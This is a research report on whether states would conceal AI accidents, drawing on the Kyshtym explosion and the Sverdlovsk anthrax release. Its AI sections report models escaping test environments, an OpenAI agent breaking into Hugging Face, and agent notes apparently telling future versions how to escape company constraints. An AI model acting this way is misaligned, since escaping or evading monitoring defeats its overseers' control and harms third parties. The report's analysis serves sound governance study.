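# State secrecy and concealed accidents: would warnings from government-run or foreign AI projects become public?

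## What the question is, and how a warning gets out of a closed programme

A concealed accident is one whose occurrence, cause or scale the responsible state knowingly withholds from the public. The best-known cases are Soviet. The Soviet Union kept secret the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym in 1957, blamed tainted meat for the anthrax that escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and at first told its citizens very little about the reactor accident at Chernobyl in 1986. The United States and Britain have also withheld facts about nuclear accidents. The disclosure lag, the time between an accident and the public learning its true cause and rough scale, has ranged from days to decades.

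This history is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies in the United States and China build most of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and both governments are building closer ties with those companies. If a model under state control caused an accident, nearly caused one, or produced an alarming test result, would people outside the project ever hear of it? In this report, a "warning" is any such evidence that a technology is dangerous.

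### The argument and the objection

Some people who worry about AI expect a smaller disaster to come before a catastrophe and frighten governments into acting. They call it a "warning shot", and their usual model is Chernobyl. The game-theory paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this as a common prediction and credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that such an event would set off global cooperation. Interviewed for Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a second-hand account of the views of an unnamed AI company head, who expects governments to step in only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster and regards that as the best case. The newsletter essay *Warning shots* reports that many people take a warning shot for granted and that some openly hope for one. It argues that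 they are wrong to wait, since governments grasped the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

The argument depends on the public learning of the accident, and several writers doubt that it would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest statement of this doubt about American projects in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.) He expects a company that reaches AGI to keep it secret for months, while a few dozen people check whether the system is trustworthy and a similarly small group of executives and officials read their reports. He also expects the company to bring in the White House early. He argues that a president who already knows of the project, and has heard that secrecy keeps it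 out of Chinese hands, will see a whistleblower as a traitor, and that the president's staff can help suppress or discredit the story.

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers made a similar case about China in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They judged AI catastrophes unusually likely to start in China, partly because the Communist Party censors information on accidents. Their colleague Hannah Kelley went further in a 2023 interview with Joe Webster, *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, saying that Beijing takes more care to hide accidents than to avoid them. She cited the harassment and detention of people who warned about HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and COVID-19 in Wuhan.

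Both sides cite Chernobyl. People who believe in warning shots see it as the disaster that made the world take the danger seriously. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, Foreign Affairs, 2023) opens with the same accident, but treats it as a failure of simple safety measures that an authoritarian government then made worse. Kokotajlo is forecasting, and Kelley is generalising from a handful of cases that she knows about because the truth came out. Neither counts how often states keep such accidents secret, or for how long. The record of earlier accidents is the closest thing to a test of their claims.

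Other critics doubt that a warning would do much good even if everyone heard it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. The size of that harm therefore doesn't affect how a player compares the two positions, and learning that it is greater than anyone thought changes little. A player who trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) cites COVID-19 as a precedent. A laboratory leak was at least a possible cause and millions died, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous went on largely as before. These are serious doubts about what follows disclosure, but there is more historical evidence on the earlier question of whether disclosure happens at all.

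### Four steps

A warning has to go through four steps before it can alarm anyone outside the programme. Someone has to notice it. The people on site have to pass it up through each level of the hierarchy to the leaders, which is called upward reporting. Someone then has to release or leak it, and outsiders have to believe it.

An invented example shows how a warning can fail at each step. A government laboratory is testing how well an unreleased model finds flaws in software. One night the model gets out of the test network and stops a city's water pumps for six hours.

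1. Nobody at the laboratory reads the logs, and the water utility blames a faulty update.
2. An engineer does read the logs and tells her team leader. He has a programme review on Friday and files the event as a network fault.
3. The team leader reports it properly, the director tells the minister, and the minister classifies the file, so that only people with security clearance may see it. The engineer would risk prison by talking.
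4. She talks to a newspaper anyway. The government blames foreign hackers, she has no documents to show, and most experts find the hackers more plausible.

Something close to the first failure happened in July 2026 at OpenAI, a company with no state secrecy to contend with. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model when the model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not say whose. According to a Reuters report summarised by Pierluigi Paganini (2026), the break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible only after reading the disclosure. One reason, Reuters' sources said, was that OpenAI runs many tests at once and staff struggle to watch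 them all. OpenAI replied that the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it asked for help revoking some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same.

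So the developer learned of its own accident from the victim. Hugging Face had what might be called an outside trace, meaning physical, medical or digital evidence of an accident that people outside the control of those responsible can see. Outside traces matter a great deal in the history of concealment because they let a warning skip the second and third steps. If the model had broken into a military network instead, the victim would have answered to the same government as any state laboratory running the test, and would probably have published nothing.

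Upward reporting is harder to observe from outside. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are drifting towards failure, as organisations did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Normalisation of deviance means coming to accept departures from the rules because nothing bad followed earlier ones. All three cases ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often the same drift ends harmlessly. Reuters' sources, as Paganini relays them, described earlier OpenAI tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and notes in which an agent apparently told future versions of itself how to escape the company's constraints. Reuters could not confirm a link to the July break-in. An organisation that regularly sees such things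 can come to treat them as routine and not report them to its leaders.

At the third step, a private developer mostly decides for itself. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which it said governments did not yet require. Companies have their own reasons to stay silent. If someone used a company's model to design a pathogen, for instance, the evidence might exist only in that company's records, and the essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) points out that the company might prefer to conceal it. When a project is classified, the state makes the decision instead and can enforce it with criminal law. The same essay concedes that nobody outside a classified setting can know the full extent of AI's use in war.

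Belief is the step people most often forget. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, complains that the term "warning shot" is circular, since in practice it means whatever event convinces the speaker. The newsletter article *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from August 2026, lists several public warnings that convinced hardly anyone. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The details came from little-known security firms, and few people in Washington reacted. Anthropic itself reported, deep in a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July break-in may have been taken seriously because the AI companies themselves stressed that it mattered. If that is right, a leaker from a classified project starts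 at a disadvantage, because she speaks without her employer's authority, against her government's denial, and often without documents.

### Three kinds of project

The people able to keep an accident quiet differ with the kind of project.

In a nationalised or centralised project, the government owns or directs the work. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what such a project would need and suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the US executive compel companies to accept defence contracts, might provide the legal power. Some supporters of nationalisation have no interest in secrecy. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) supports public ownership for the public good. Whatever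 the motive, one government would employ the witnesses, hold the logs and decide what to classify.

In the United States, a private company under government secrecy orders is a more likely arrangement than a nationalized one, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The mid-2026 article judged neither country close to formally seizing its AI companies. It expects the companies to stay private while Washington adds reporting duties, security clearances and classified streams of development. An executive order of June 2026 already invites them to give the government access to new models for classified testing up to 30 days before release. A comment on *Soft nationalization* distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it, and says the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. Under this arrangement, more people are in a position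 to notice a danger, including employees, investors and the cloud companies whose computers run the models. A secrecy order can bind many of them, but only if the government thinks to include them.

The third kind is a foreign developer, which for American and European readers mostly means a Chinese one. The Cairo Review describes China's approach as "state steering" rather than "nationalisation", because Beijing can direct companies through licensing, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels, and so has little need to own them. It found no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry. Most, then, are commercial firms, but they operate in a country whose government censors the news. Foreigners cannot subpoena them, and no Chinese legislator will hold a hearing on a foreigner's behalf. Foreigners have to rely on traces visible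 from outside, intelligence, and whatever the developers publish. Some Chinese developers publish a good deal, including open weights, the parameters of a model, which let anyone run it and test it. This helps outsiders find dangers in a released model, but not learn about an accident with an unreleased one.

The term "government-run AI project" covers the first kind. It also covers the second and third when the state directly controls development through a contract or compulsion.

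### Hiding the event, its cause or its scale

Concealment comes in degrees. A state can hide that an accident happened at all, as the Soviet Union did with Kyshtym. It can admit the event and lie about the cause, as with Sverdlovsk, or admit both and play down the scale, as in the first days after Chernobyl. Each degree weakens a warning differently. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions that an event must meet to provoke an effective response. Among other things, it must make a strong impression, come early enough to act on, and look to the public like the work of AI. If a state lies about the cause, the event fails the last condition even when everyone can see the harm. The essay's example is a pandemic. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen that someone designed with AI's help might carry no sign of it.

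For AI, the cause may well be the easiest of the three to hide. In the invented example, the whole city knows the taps ran dry, but the evidence of why they did is in the laboratory's logs.

A hidden cause can be hard to tell from one that nobody has yet worked out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that after OpenAI admitted the July break-in, its president dodged journalists' questions while other executives pressed the company to explain the model's behaviour. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report once its review was complete, and by 29 July it had brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess that behaviour. During those weeks, an outsider could not have told whether OpenAI was investigating honestly or stalling. By definition, a concealed accident is one that is knowingly concealed, and in the historical cases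 it often takes internal documents to show what officials knew and when.

The record should also include accidents that governments disclosed. Even if every concealed accident had happened at a military site, that would prove little until someone checked whether governments had also announced accidents at military sites. This comparison is especially important because we can study only the concealed accidents that eventually came out. Disclosed cases also show who carried a warning through all four steps, and what happened to them as a result. There is already at least one disclosed case in AI. LawAI (2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced a serious containment failure of its own, in the same weeks as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The institute is a government body, but its job is to test other people's models, and it had no frontier programme of its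 own to protect.

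## The Kyshtym explosion of 1957 and the silence of the CIA

The Mayak plant in the southern Urals made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves a liquid so radioactive that it heats itself, and Mayak kept this waste in buried steel tanks cooled by water flowing around them. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a town about 15 kilometres away.

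Two accounts reprinted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* differ on why the tank lost its cooling. James Mahaffey writes in *Atomic Accidents* that a cooling pipe broke in 1956 and that the engineers shut off the water rather than dig up the tank to repair the pipe. Akleyev and colleagues, who drew on Soviet-era records for a 2017 paper, write that the temperature controls on tank 14 failed, leaving it with too little cooling water. The accounts agree on what happened next. The water boiled away and the dry salts heated to about 350°C. According to Mahaffey, the salts were a mixture of nitrates and acetates, much like the fertiliser-and-fuel explosive used in mining. On 29 September 1957 the tank exploded with the force of up to 100 tons of TNT and threw off its 160-ton concrete lid.

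The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but the tank held about 20 million curies of radioactivity. About 90 per cent of it fell within five kilometres. The wind carried the other two million curies north-north-east over farms and villages.

According to Thomas Rabl's 2012 article for the Environment & Society Portal, residents saw a blue-violet light in the sky, and the regional press speculated that the northern lights had come unusually far south. Within days, officials ordered farmers to slaughter their animals, bury their crops and plough up their fields. They moved more than 11,000 people out of more than 20 villages, demolished the houses, and gave no reason. Rabl thinks local people guessed it anyway, because waste that Mayak had dumped in the Techa River had already made villagers downstream ill.

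### What the CIA heard

Garbled news reached the West within months. In April 1958 a Danish newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident" in the Soviet Union, but connected it with nuclear weapons tests. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper reported, more accurately, a serious accident at an atomic plant. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) mentions both reports, which had no further effect.

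The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) heard more about the accident than the newspapers did. Some of its reports are in a file that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, compiled in 1978 and later released as *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. The earliest dates from May 1958. Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels World's Fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring, and said that people all over the Soviet Union knew of it. In March 1959 an informant described a panic in the town of Kamensk-Uralskiy after an accident at a plant near Kasli in the winter of 1957. The informant said that the authorities had shut every food shop, and that leading citizens had angered everyone else by carrying personal radiation counters. A report from August 1959 mentioned contaminated soil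 and resettled villages.

The most detailed of the early reports, from February 1961, came from someone who had worked in Chelyabinsk. This informant had heard that waste from a nuclear plant near Kyshtym had contaminated large areas, that the government had burned down villages and built new ones, and that health officials checked the peasants' produce at the market gate. The informant dated an explosion at the plant to March 1958 but could not say whether it was nuclear or chemical.

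The reports the CIA has released show that it knew something serious had happened near Kyshtym but not what it was. They don't support Rabl's claim that by 1960 the agency had a clear picture of what had happened, thanks to informants and aerial photographs. The reports that date the explosion put it anywhere from about 1956 to 1958, and none of the early ones mentions a waste tank. As late as January 1977, an informant suggested that the empty land was the site of a 20-megaton bomb test, which he had seen in a secret Soviet film. The CIA may have known more, since it withheld another 15 documents, most of them from 1958 to 1963.

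### Medvedev, and the deer

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, made the accident public almost in passing, in an essay on how Soviet scientists had come to defy Khrushchev. *Two decades of dissidence*, published in the New Scientist of 4 November 1976, gave a disaster in the Urals as one of the reasons. Medvedev wrote that buried reactor waste had overheated and erupted "like a violent volcano", and that the fallout had affected tens of thousands of people and killed hundreds. The essay also described a 1960 rocket explosion that killed Marshal Nedelin and dozens of engineers, which the Soviet press had passed off as a plane crash.

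Medvedev wrote as if everyone already knew about the waste explosion, but he wrongly dated it to 1958 and placed it near a town called Blagoveshensk, which is on the other side of the Urals. In December 1976 CIA photo analysts therefore searched the area around that town and reported no waste burial site. Two months later an official at the government's energy agency wrote that it had no information on any atomic activity there. He added that Medvedev might have the place wrong, and that several vague rumours of an accident in the Urals had come in during the 1950s.

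Medvedev then looked for proof in the scientific literature. He reasoned that Soviet ecologists would never pass up the chance to study such a large contaminated area, so their papers ought to reveal the accident. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, did the same with at least 115 papers. One of the researchers, Stanley Auerbach, explained the reasoning to the NRC's commissioners in May 1979, and the transcript is the NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979).

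The papers never mentioned an accident. They described land "experimentally" contaminated, or referred to a single treatment. But the soil held up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre, far more than Auerbach thought anyone would spread on purpose. The area also had to be large. One team had collected 21 contaminated deer, which range widely and must have belonged to a bigger herd, and others had studied contaminated lakes of up to about 20 square kilometres. Only one paper named Chelyabinsk province. The Oak Ridge group listed the trees, animals and soils in all the others and found that Chelyabinsk was the only region of the Soviet Union with that combination.

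The mix of isotopes in the Urals pointed to a plant that processed nuclear waste. Fission produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 in nearly equal amounts, and the ratio between them stays close to one for years, but the soil held more than 100 times as much strontium as caesium. A bomb or a burst reactor would have scattered both, so somebody must have removed the caesium first. The lakes had also held a lot of cerium-144, which decays quickly, so the waste had been only a year or two old when it escaped.

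On this evidence Auerbach disagreed with Medvedev about the kind of waste, arguing that it was too fresh to have come from an old burial ground. He also thought Medvedev had overestimated the strontium in one lake about a thousandfold by assuming that everything in the surrounding land had drained into it. *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), by Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, estimated that the authorities had resettled people from between 100 and 1,000 square kilometres. It suggested that outdated methods of storing waste and separating caesium were the likely cause, but did not attribute the contamination to a single event.

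Soviet records later confirmed the Oak Ridge group's conclusions. According to Akleyev and colleagues, the waste in tank 14 was about a year old, and the plant had already extracted the caesium. The group had worked this out in Tennessee from ecology papers available in libraries. In this report's terms, those papers were an outside trace, and Soviet censors had approved them for publication.

### The experts who did not believe it

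Much of the American nuclear establishment took the opposite view. In January 1978 Dale Myers, an under secretary at the Department of Energy, told a congressional committee chairman that the department had known of the accident for some time before the CIA reports came out. But he saw no basis for blaming nuclear waste. The department had studied its own waste and been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which it exploded, and Myers assumed that the Soviets stored theirs in much the same way.

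Stratton and colleagues argued similarly in Science in 1979, in passages that Understanding Society reprints. They argued that engineers know exactly how much heat fission products give off and can design a reliable way to remove it. They proposed that the contamination was fallout from bomb tests at Novaya Zemlya, more than 1,000 miles to the north. They also found it hard to believe that only one person would have described such a disaster in more than 20 years. By then the CIA had released reports from several people who had described something similar, though in less detail.

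Soran and Stillman wrote their analysis at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, at the Department of Energy's request. They accepted that the land was contaminated but denied that a waste accident had caused it. In their account, Mayak's reactors had discharged radioactive cooling water into the Techa, a river with roughly a thousandth of the flow of the Columbia, which cooled the American reactors at Hanford. They believed that fumes from the plant's chimney had fallen as acid rain and killed the vegetation, and that the Soviets had then emptied the villages and burned the houses to keep people away from the river. Soran and Stillman concluded that the disaster was probably a series of minor incidents and sloppy practices, embellished by rumour.

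Much of this was true, and Mayak had poisoned the Techa long before 1957. But Soran and Stillman were wrong to treat the river's contamination as a reason to doubt the explosion, because the same careless plant could easily have caused both. The missing caesium should also have made them more cautious. They suggested that dust from a dried-up waste pond might have spread part of the contamination, but they expected such a pond to be rich in both strontium and caesium, and they did not explain why the caesium was missing. They also considered that ammonium nitrate and a solvent might have exploded in the pond. The chemistry was close to correct, but the explosion happened in a waste tank.

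Understanding Society traces the American errors to a belief that the Soviets could run a safe waste store. The Soviets had the engineering for it, but their management was hopeless. This explanation fits Myers and Stratton well, but it fits Soran and Stillman less well because their whole thesis was Soviet carelessness. All four were writing while Americans argued over what to do with their own nuclear waste, and Soran and Stillman acknowledged that the allegations bore heavily on that question. The experts best placed to judge Medvedev's story therefore worked for institutions that had reason to hope it was false, though this doesn't prove bad faith.

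The Soviet government confirmed the accident on 16 June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, a deputy minister said that a tank of radioactive waste had exploded and released two million curies, and that the authorities had evacuated more than 10,000 people. The official news agency, Tass, said that nobody had been hurt and that the state had kept the accident secret because the plant was military. Readers of the New Scientist therefore learned of the explosion after 19 years, and the Soviet public after nearly 32.

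Medvedev was right about the waste but probably wrong about the deaths. Akleyev and colleagues attribute 27 of the 1,426 cancers among the exposed population to the accident, and found no more deaths from leukaemia over 30 years than among unexposed people. Even the admission may have understated the contaminated area. The strip the minister described covers about 900 square kilometres, while Akleyev and colleagues map 23,000, though the two figures may be based on different levels of contamination.

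### Why did the CIA keep quiet?

The CIA had reports of a Soviet nuclear disaster from 1958, at the height of the Cold War, but released them only in November 1977, after the anti-nuclear group Critical Mass had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported the group's charge that the agency had withheld the story for nearly 20 years. A CIA spokesman replied that the documents would have to stand on their own two feet. The case suggests that foreign intelligence services might not reveal accidents at secret AI projects, even though governments have an obvious motive to expose a rival's accidents.

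Rabl writes that the agency withheld the documents to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, where the United States made its own plutonium. Others have repeated the claim, but none of the released papers from before 1976 mentions the industry.

The best evidence for this explanation is a later memo, the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), sent to the agency's director that October. It recommended against publishing an unclassified account because Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and waste, and the agency might "get caught in the middle". So domestic nuclear politics did count against disclosure, at least by then. But the memo doesn't read like an attempt to shield the industry. A panel of advisers had proposed publication to correct the "greatly exaggerated" stories in the press, and the memo's author agreed that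 they were exaggerated, calling an explosion in a waste store "scientifically incredible". An agency trying to protect nuclear power would have had good reason to publish that opinion, but the CIA wanted to stay out of the argument.

For each of the 15 documents it withheld, the CIA cited its legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, which also covers details of its staff. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, has found that decades later the agency was still cutting anything that might identify its informants from other reports on the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1950s. Many of these informants were Soviet citizens or had family in the country, and the danger to them was real. But the Freedom of Information Act has no exemption for embarrassment, so an agency that wanted to hide something embarrassing would have cited the same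 clause.

The need to protect sources explains why the documents were secret better than it explains why Washington said nothing about the accident. If people all over the Soviet Union knew of an explosion, as the Brussels informants said, Washington could have mentioned it without exposing anyone. The most likely explanation is that the reports were vague and contradictory, they arrived already classified, and nobody had the job of telling the public about Soviet accidents. Once people began to ask, the officials who might have answered had convinced themselves that waste could not explode. Officials may have deliberately kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry, and the withheld documents might show that they did, but so far this is an inference.

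### Other accidents in the files

The CIA also kept silent about the contamination of the Techa River. The February 1961 informant reported that the river had been highly radioactive as early as 1954, and described seeing signs on a bridge in 1960 that forbade people to drink from it. This was more specific than anything the agency had on the explosion, and it concerned a danger to people who still lived along the river. The public learned of it only when Critical Mass obtained the file.

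It is harder to establish whether intelligence services kept quiet about other nuclear accidents. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* reported in 1980 that Western intelligence and nuclear agencies had known about Kyshtym before Medvedev wrote about it. The article was mainly about an alleged accident at the Beloyarsk power station, also in the Urals. Local people were convinced that this accident had happened, but the article did not establish what Western governments knew about it.

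The file also shows the risk of publishing everything. Two reports from December 1961 describe a second large explosion in Chelyabinsk province, which one dates to May 1961 and the other to April 1960. They describe red dust on the trees, leaves that curled up and dropped, and patients with peeling skin arriving at a Chelyabinsk hospital by night. Soviet radio had apparently blamed the United States for poisoning the rain. These details are as vivid as anything the CIA heard about the 1957 explosion, but the Soviet admission of 1989, as the Los Angeles Times reported it, mentioned only one explosion. If the agency had announced both in 1961, it might have been wrong about one of them, and it had no good way of telling which.

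## The Sverdlovsk anthrax release of 1979 and the accusation many scientists doubted

The CIA kept what it had heard about Kyshtym to itself. But when an anthrax epidemic struck Sverdlovsk, a large city in the same region, in 1979, the US government publicly blamed Moscow within a year. The government was right about the cause, though many Western scientists, including the biologist who later proved it, doubted the accusation through the 1980s.

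### An epidemic blamed on meat

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million inhabitants. Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory with apartment blocks for about 5,000 people, was in the south of the city. From 4 April 1979, people in the southern districts fell ill with fever, coughs and difficulty breathing, and those who died usually died within about three days. By 11 April, laboratory tests had confirmed anthrax.

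Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals. Its spores can survive in soil for years, and people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The skin form usually heals, but the other two are usually fatal if untreated. Those two are very hard to tell apart by symptoms alone, which made a false explanation easier to sustain.

The authorities told local people about the disease but blamed it on meat from sick animals. They used newspapers, posters and leaflets to warn people not to buy uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints burned any they found. A court sentenced two people for selling meat from sick animals. Clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible.

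Fire brigades washed building walls and trees in the worst-hit district, which would be an odd precaution if bad meat had caused the outbreak, as officials claimed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital and public health records. Local medical officials described the seizure years later to Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), whose study *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* is the main source on what happened.

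### Washington's charge

In October 1979 a Russian-language publication in Frankfurt carried a vague report of a germ accident. Early in 1980 it identified the city as Sverdlovsk and the disease as anthrax, and reported that an explosion at a military base had killed about a thousand people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American response through declassified files. At first the CIA thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons laboratory. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city.

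In March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. Leaks from the White House put the accusation in newspapers around the world before the answer came. The Soviet government again blamed tainted meat, and Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

The accusation was serious because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or produce such weapons, though it allows defensive research. In a 1980 assessment, reprinted as the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, American intelligence agencies saw a "high probability" that Sverdlovsk still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented, agreeing that the accident pointed to stocks of a weapons agent but not that the laboratory was still producing any.

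The Americans had many of the details wrong. Estimates of the death toll ran as high as 2,000, but the true figure was probably just under 70. The CIA believed that the army had handled the outbreak almost alone and had kept civilian doctors away from the patients, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers played little or no part in the medical response. Soviet doctors could therefore truthfully deny much of the American account.

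### Why the Soviet account seemed plausible

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to help assess the evidence. Interviewed at 94 for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he said the timing had bothered him. Textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days, but new cases had appeared for six weeks. Contaminated meat kept in refrigerators could explain the later cases better than a cloud of spores, which would have passed quickly.

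The government's analysts saw the same difficulty and proposed two waves of infection, the first among people who breathed in spores and the second among people who later ate meat from cattle that the cloud had infected. Meselson objected that the intelligence contained no sign of intestinal anthrax. Both sides had trusted the textbook incubation period, which was based on very few human cases. Experiments on monkeys, published in the 1950s and 1960s, had already shown that inhaled spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and cause disease up to about 90 days after exposure.

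Meselson also gave weight to the account of Donald Ellis, an American physicist who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979 and noticed nothing unusual. His account was poor evidence for either side, because he also missed the roadblocks, the posters and the vaccination campaign, all of which the Soviet government acknowledged.

Meselson spent years trying to visit Sverdlovsk. One Soviet official seemed willing, then backed out after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Another sent a telex saying he had gone there himself, to save Meselson the trouble, and had found nothing.

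In August 1986 the Soviet government invited Meselson to Moscow instead, to meet four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. His memo of the talks, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), records their detailed account. They counted 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all from the intestinal form. They traced the outbreak to a single 29-ton lot of bone meal from a plant at Aramil, south-east of the city. They said workers there had failed to sterilise it properly and had moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows, and that farmers had fed it to their animals and sold the meat privately. One physician projected 14 colour autopsy photographs showing damaged intestines, and said that the lungs had been free of bleeding.

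Some of what they told him looks strange in hindsight. No two patients came from the same household, although families share meat, and only one patient was a child. The physicians later explained that families saved meat for whoever did the heaviest work, and that children ate inspected meat at school.

Other scientists were more easily persuaded than Meselson. A member of a US National Academy of Sciences committee that went to Moscow that October judged the Soviet account "very likely to be true" in a memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance with the BW Disarmament* (1986). He found the account plausible and internally consistent, dismissed most of the émigrés' testimony as hearsay, and saw the briefings as part of a new Soviet openness about disasters since Chernobyl. But he warned that explaining the epidemic would not settle what he called the central question,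 whether the Soviet Union was doing secret weapons work.

In April 1988 three Soviet physicians presented their case in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. Meselson then wrote an article for the Federation of American Scientists, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). He told Statecraft that he had merely written down what the Russians told him and should have made clear that he didn't necessarily believe it. But in the article he called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and suggested that more Soviet documents might remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. According to Wampler and Blanton, he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

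He had been shown photographs but no tissue that an independent pathologist could examine. He had no list of the dead with their addresses and workplaces, and no chance to question their families. Everything he knew about the patients came from people the Soviet state had chosen. The physicians may have believed what they told him. One of them, Olga Yampolskaya, later joined his investigation.

### What Moscow knew, and what Yeltsin admitted

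By the end of the 1980s, some senior Soviet officials had reason to doubt the meat story, but they decided to keep it. Hoffman (2010) published translations of their papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. A draft memo from December 1989 recorded the decision while hinting that the military compound might be to blame. When the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the matter was under investigation, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that sharing information would contradict earlier Soviet statements. The foreign ministry backed down. In May 1990 a Politburo member sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the whole weapons programme. Hoffman concludes from this that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world.

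Soviet ministries could keep secrets even from each other. Meselson recalls that he once gave the coordinates of Compound 19 to a Soviet diplomat who had asked for them, because the foreign ministry had to declare them under the treaty and could not get them from the defence ministry.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain and described a huge programme. The British and American governments now had a witness from inside it, but they raised the matter privately. Washington had been much more public with its accusations in 1980, when it had only satellite pictures, intercepts and second-hand stories. How publicly it accused the Soviet Union therefore did not show how strong its evidence was.

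Soviet journalists reopened the case in 1990 by interviewing local doctors who doubted the meat story. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who was now president of Russia and had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, privately told President Bush that the outbreak had come from a weapons facility. That May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "that our military development was the cause". Asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he replied that nobody had asked him. His public admission came 13 years after the outbreak.

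Yeltsin gave no details, and other Russian officials contradicted him. The head of his own committee on biological disarmament soon doubted that the infection had come from the laboratory. In 1998 a general at the defence ministry claimed to have compared three explanations on a computer and found that the most likely was sabotage by someone trying to discredit the laboratory.

### The 1994 study

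Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992 with a team that included his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. The KGB had the hospital records, but two local pathologists still had notes on 42 autopsies. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), Meselson reported the pathologists' evidence that the dead had inhaled the spores. It contradicted what the physicians had told him in Moscow but did not show where the spores had come from.

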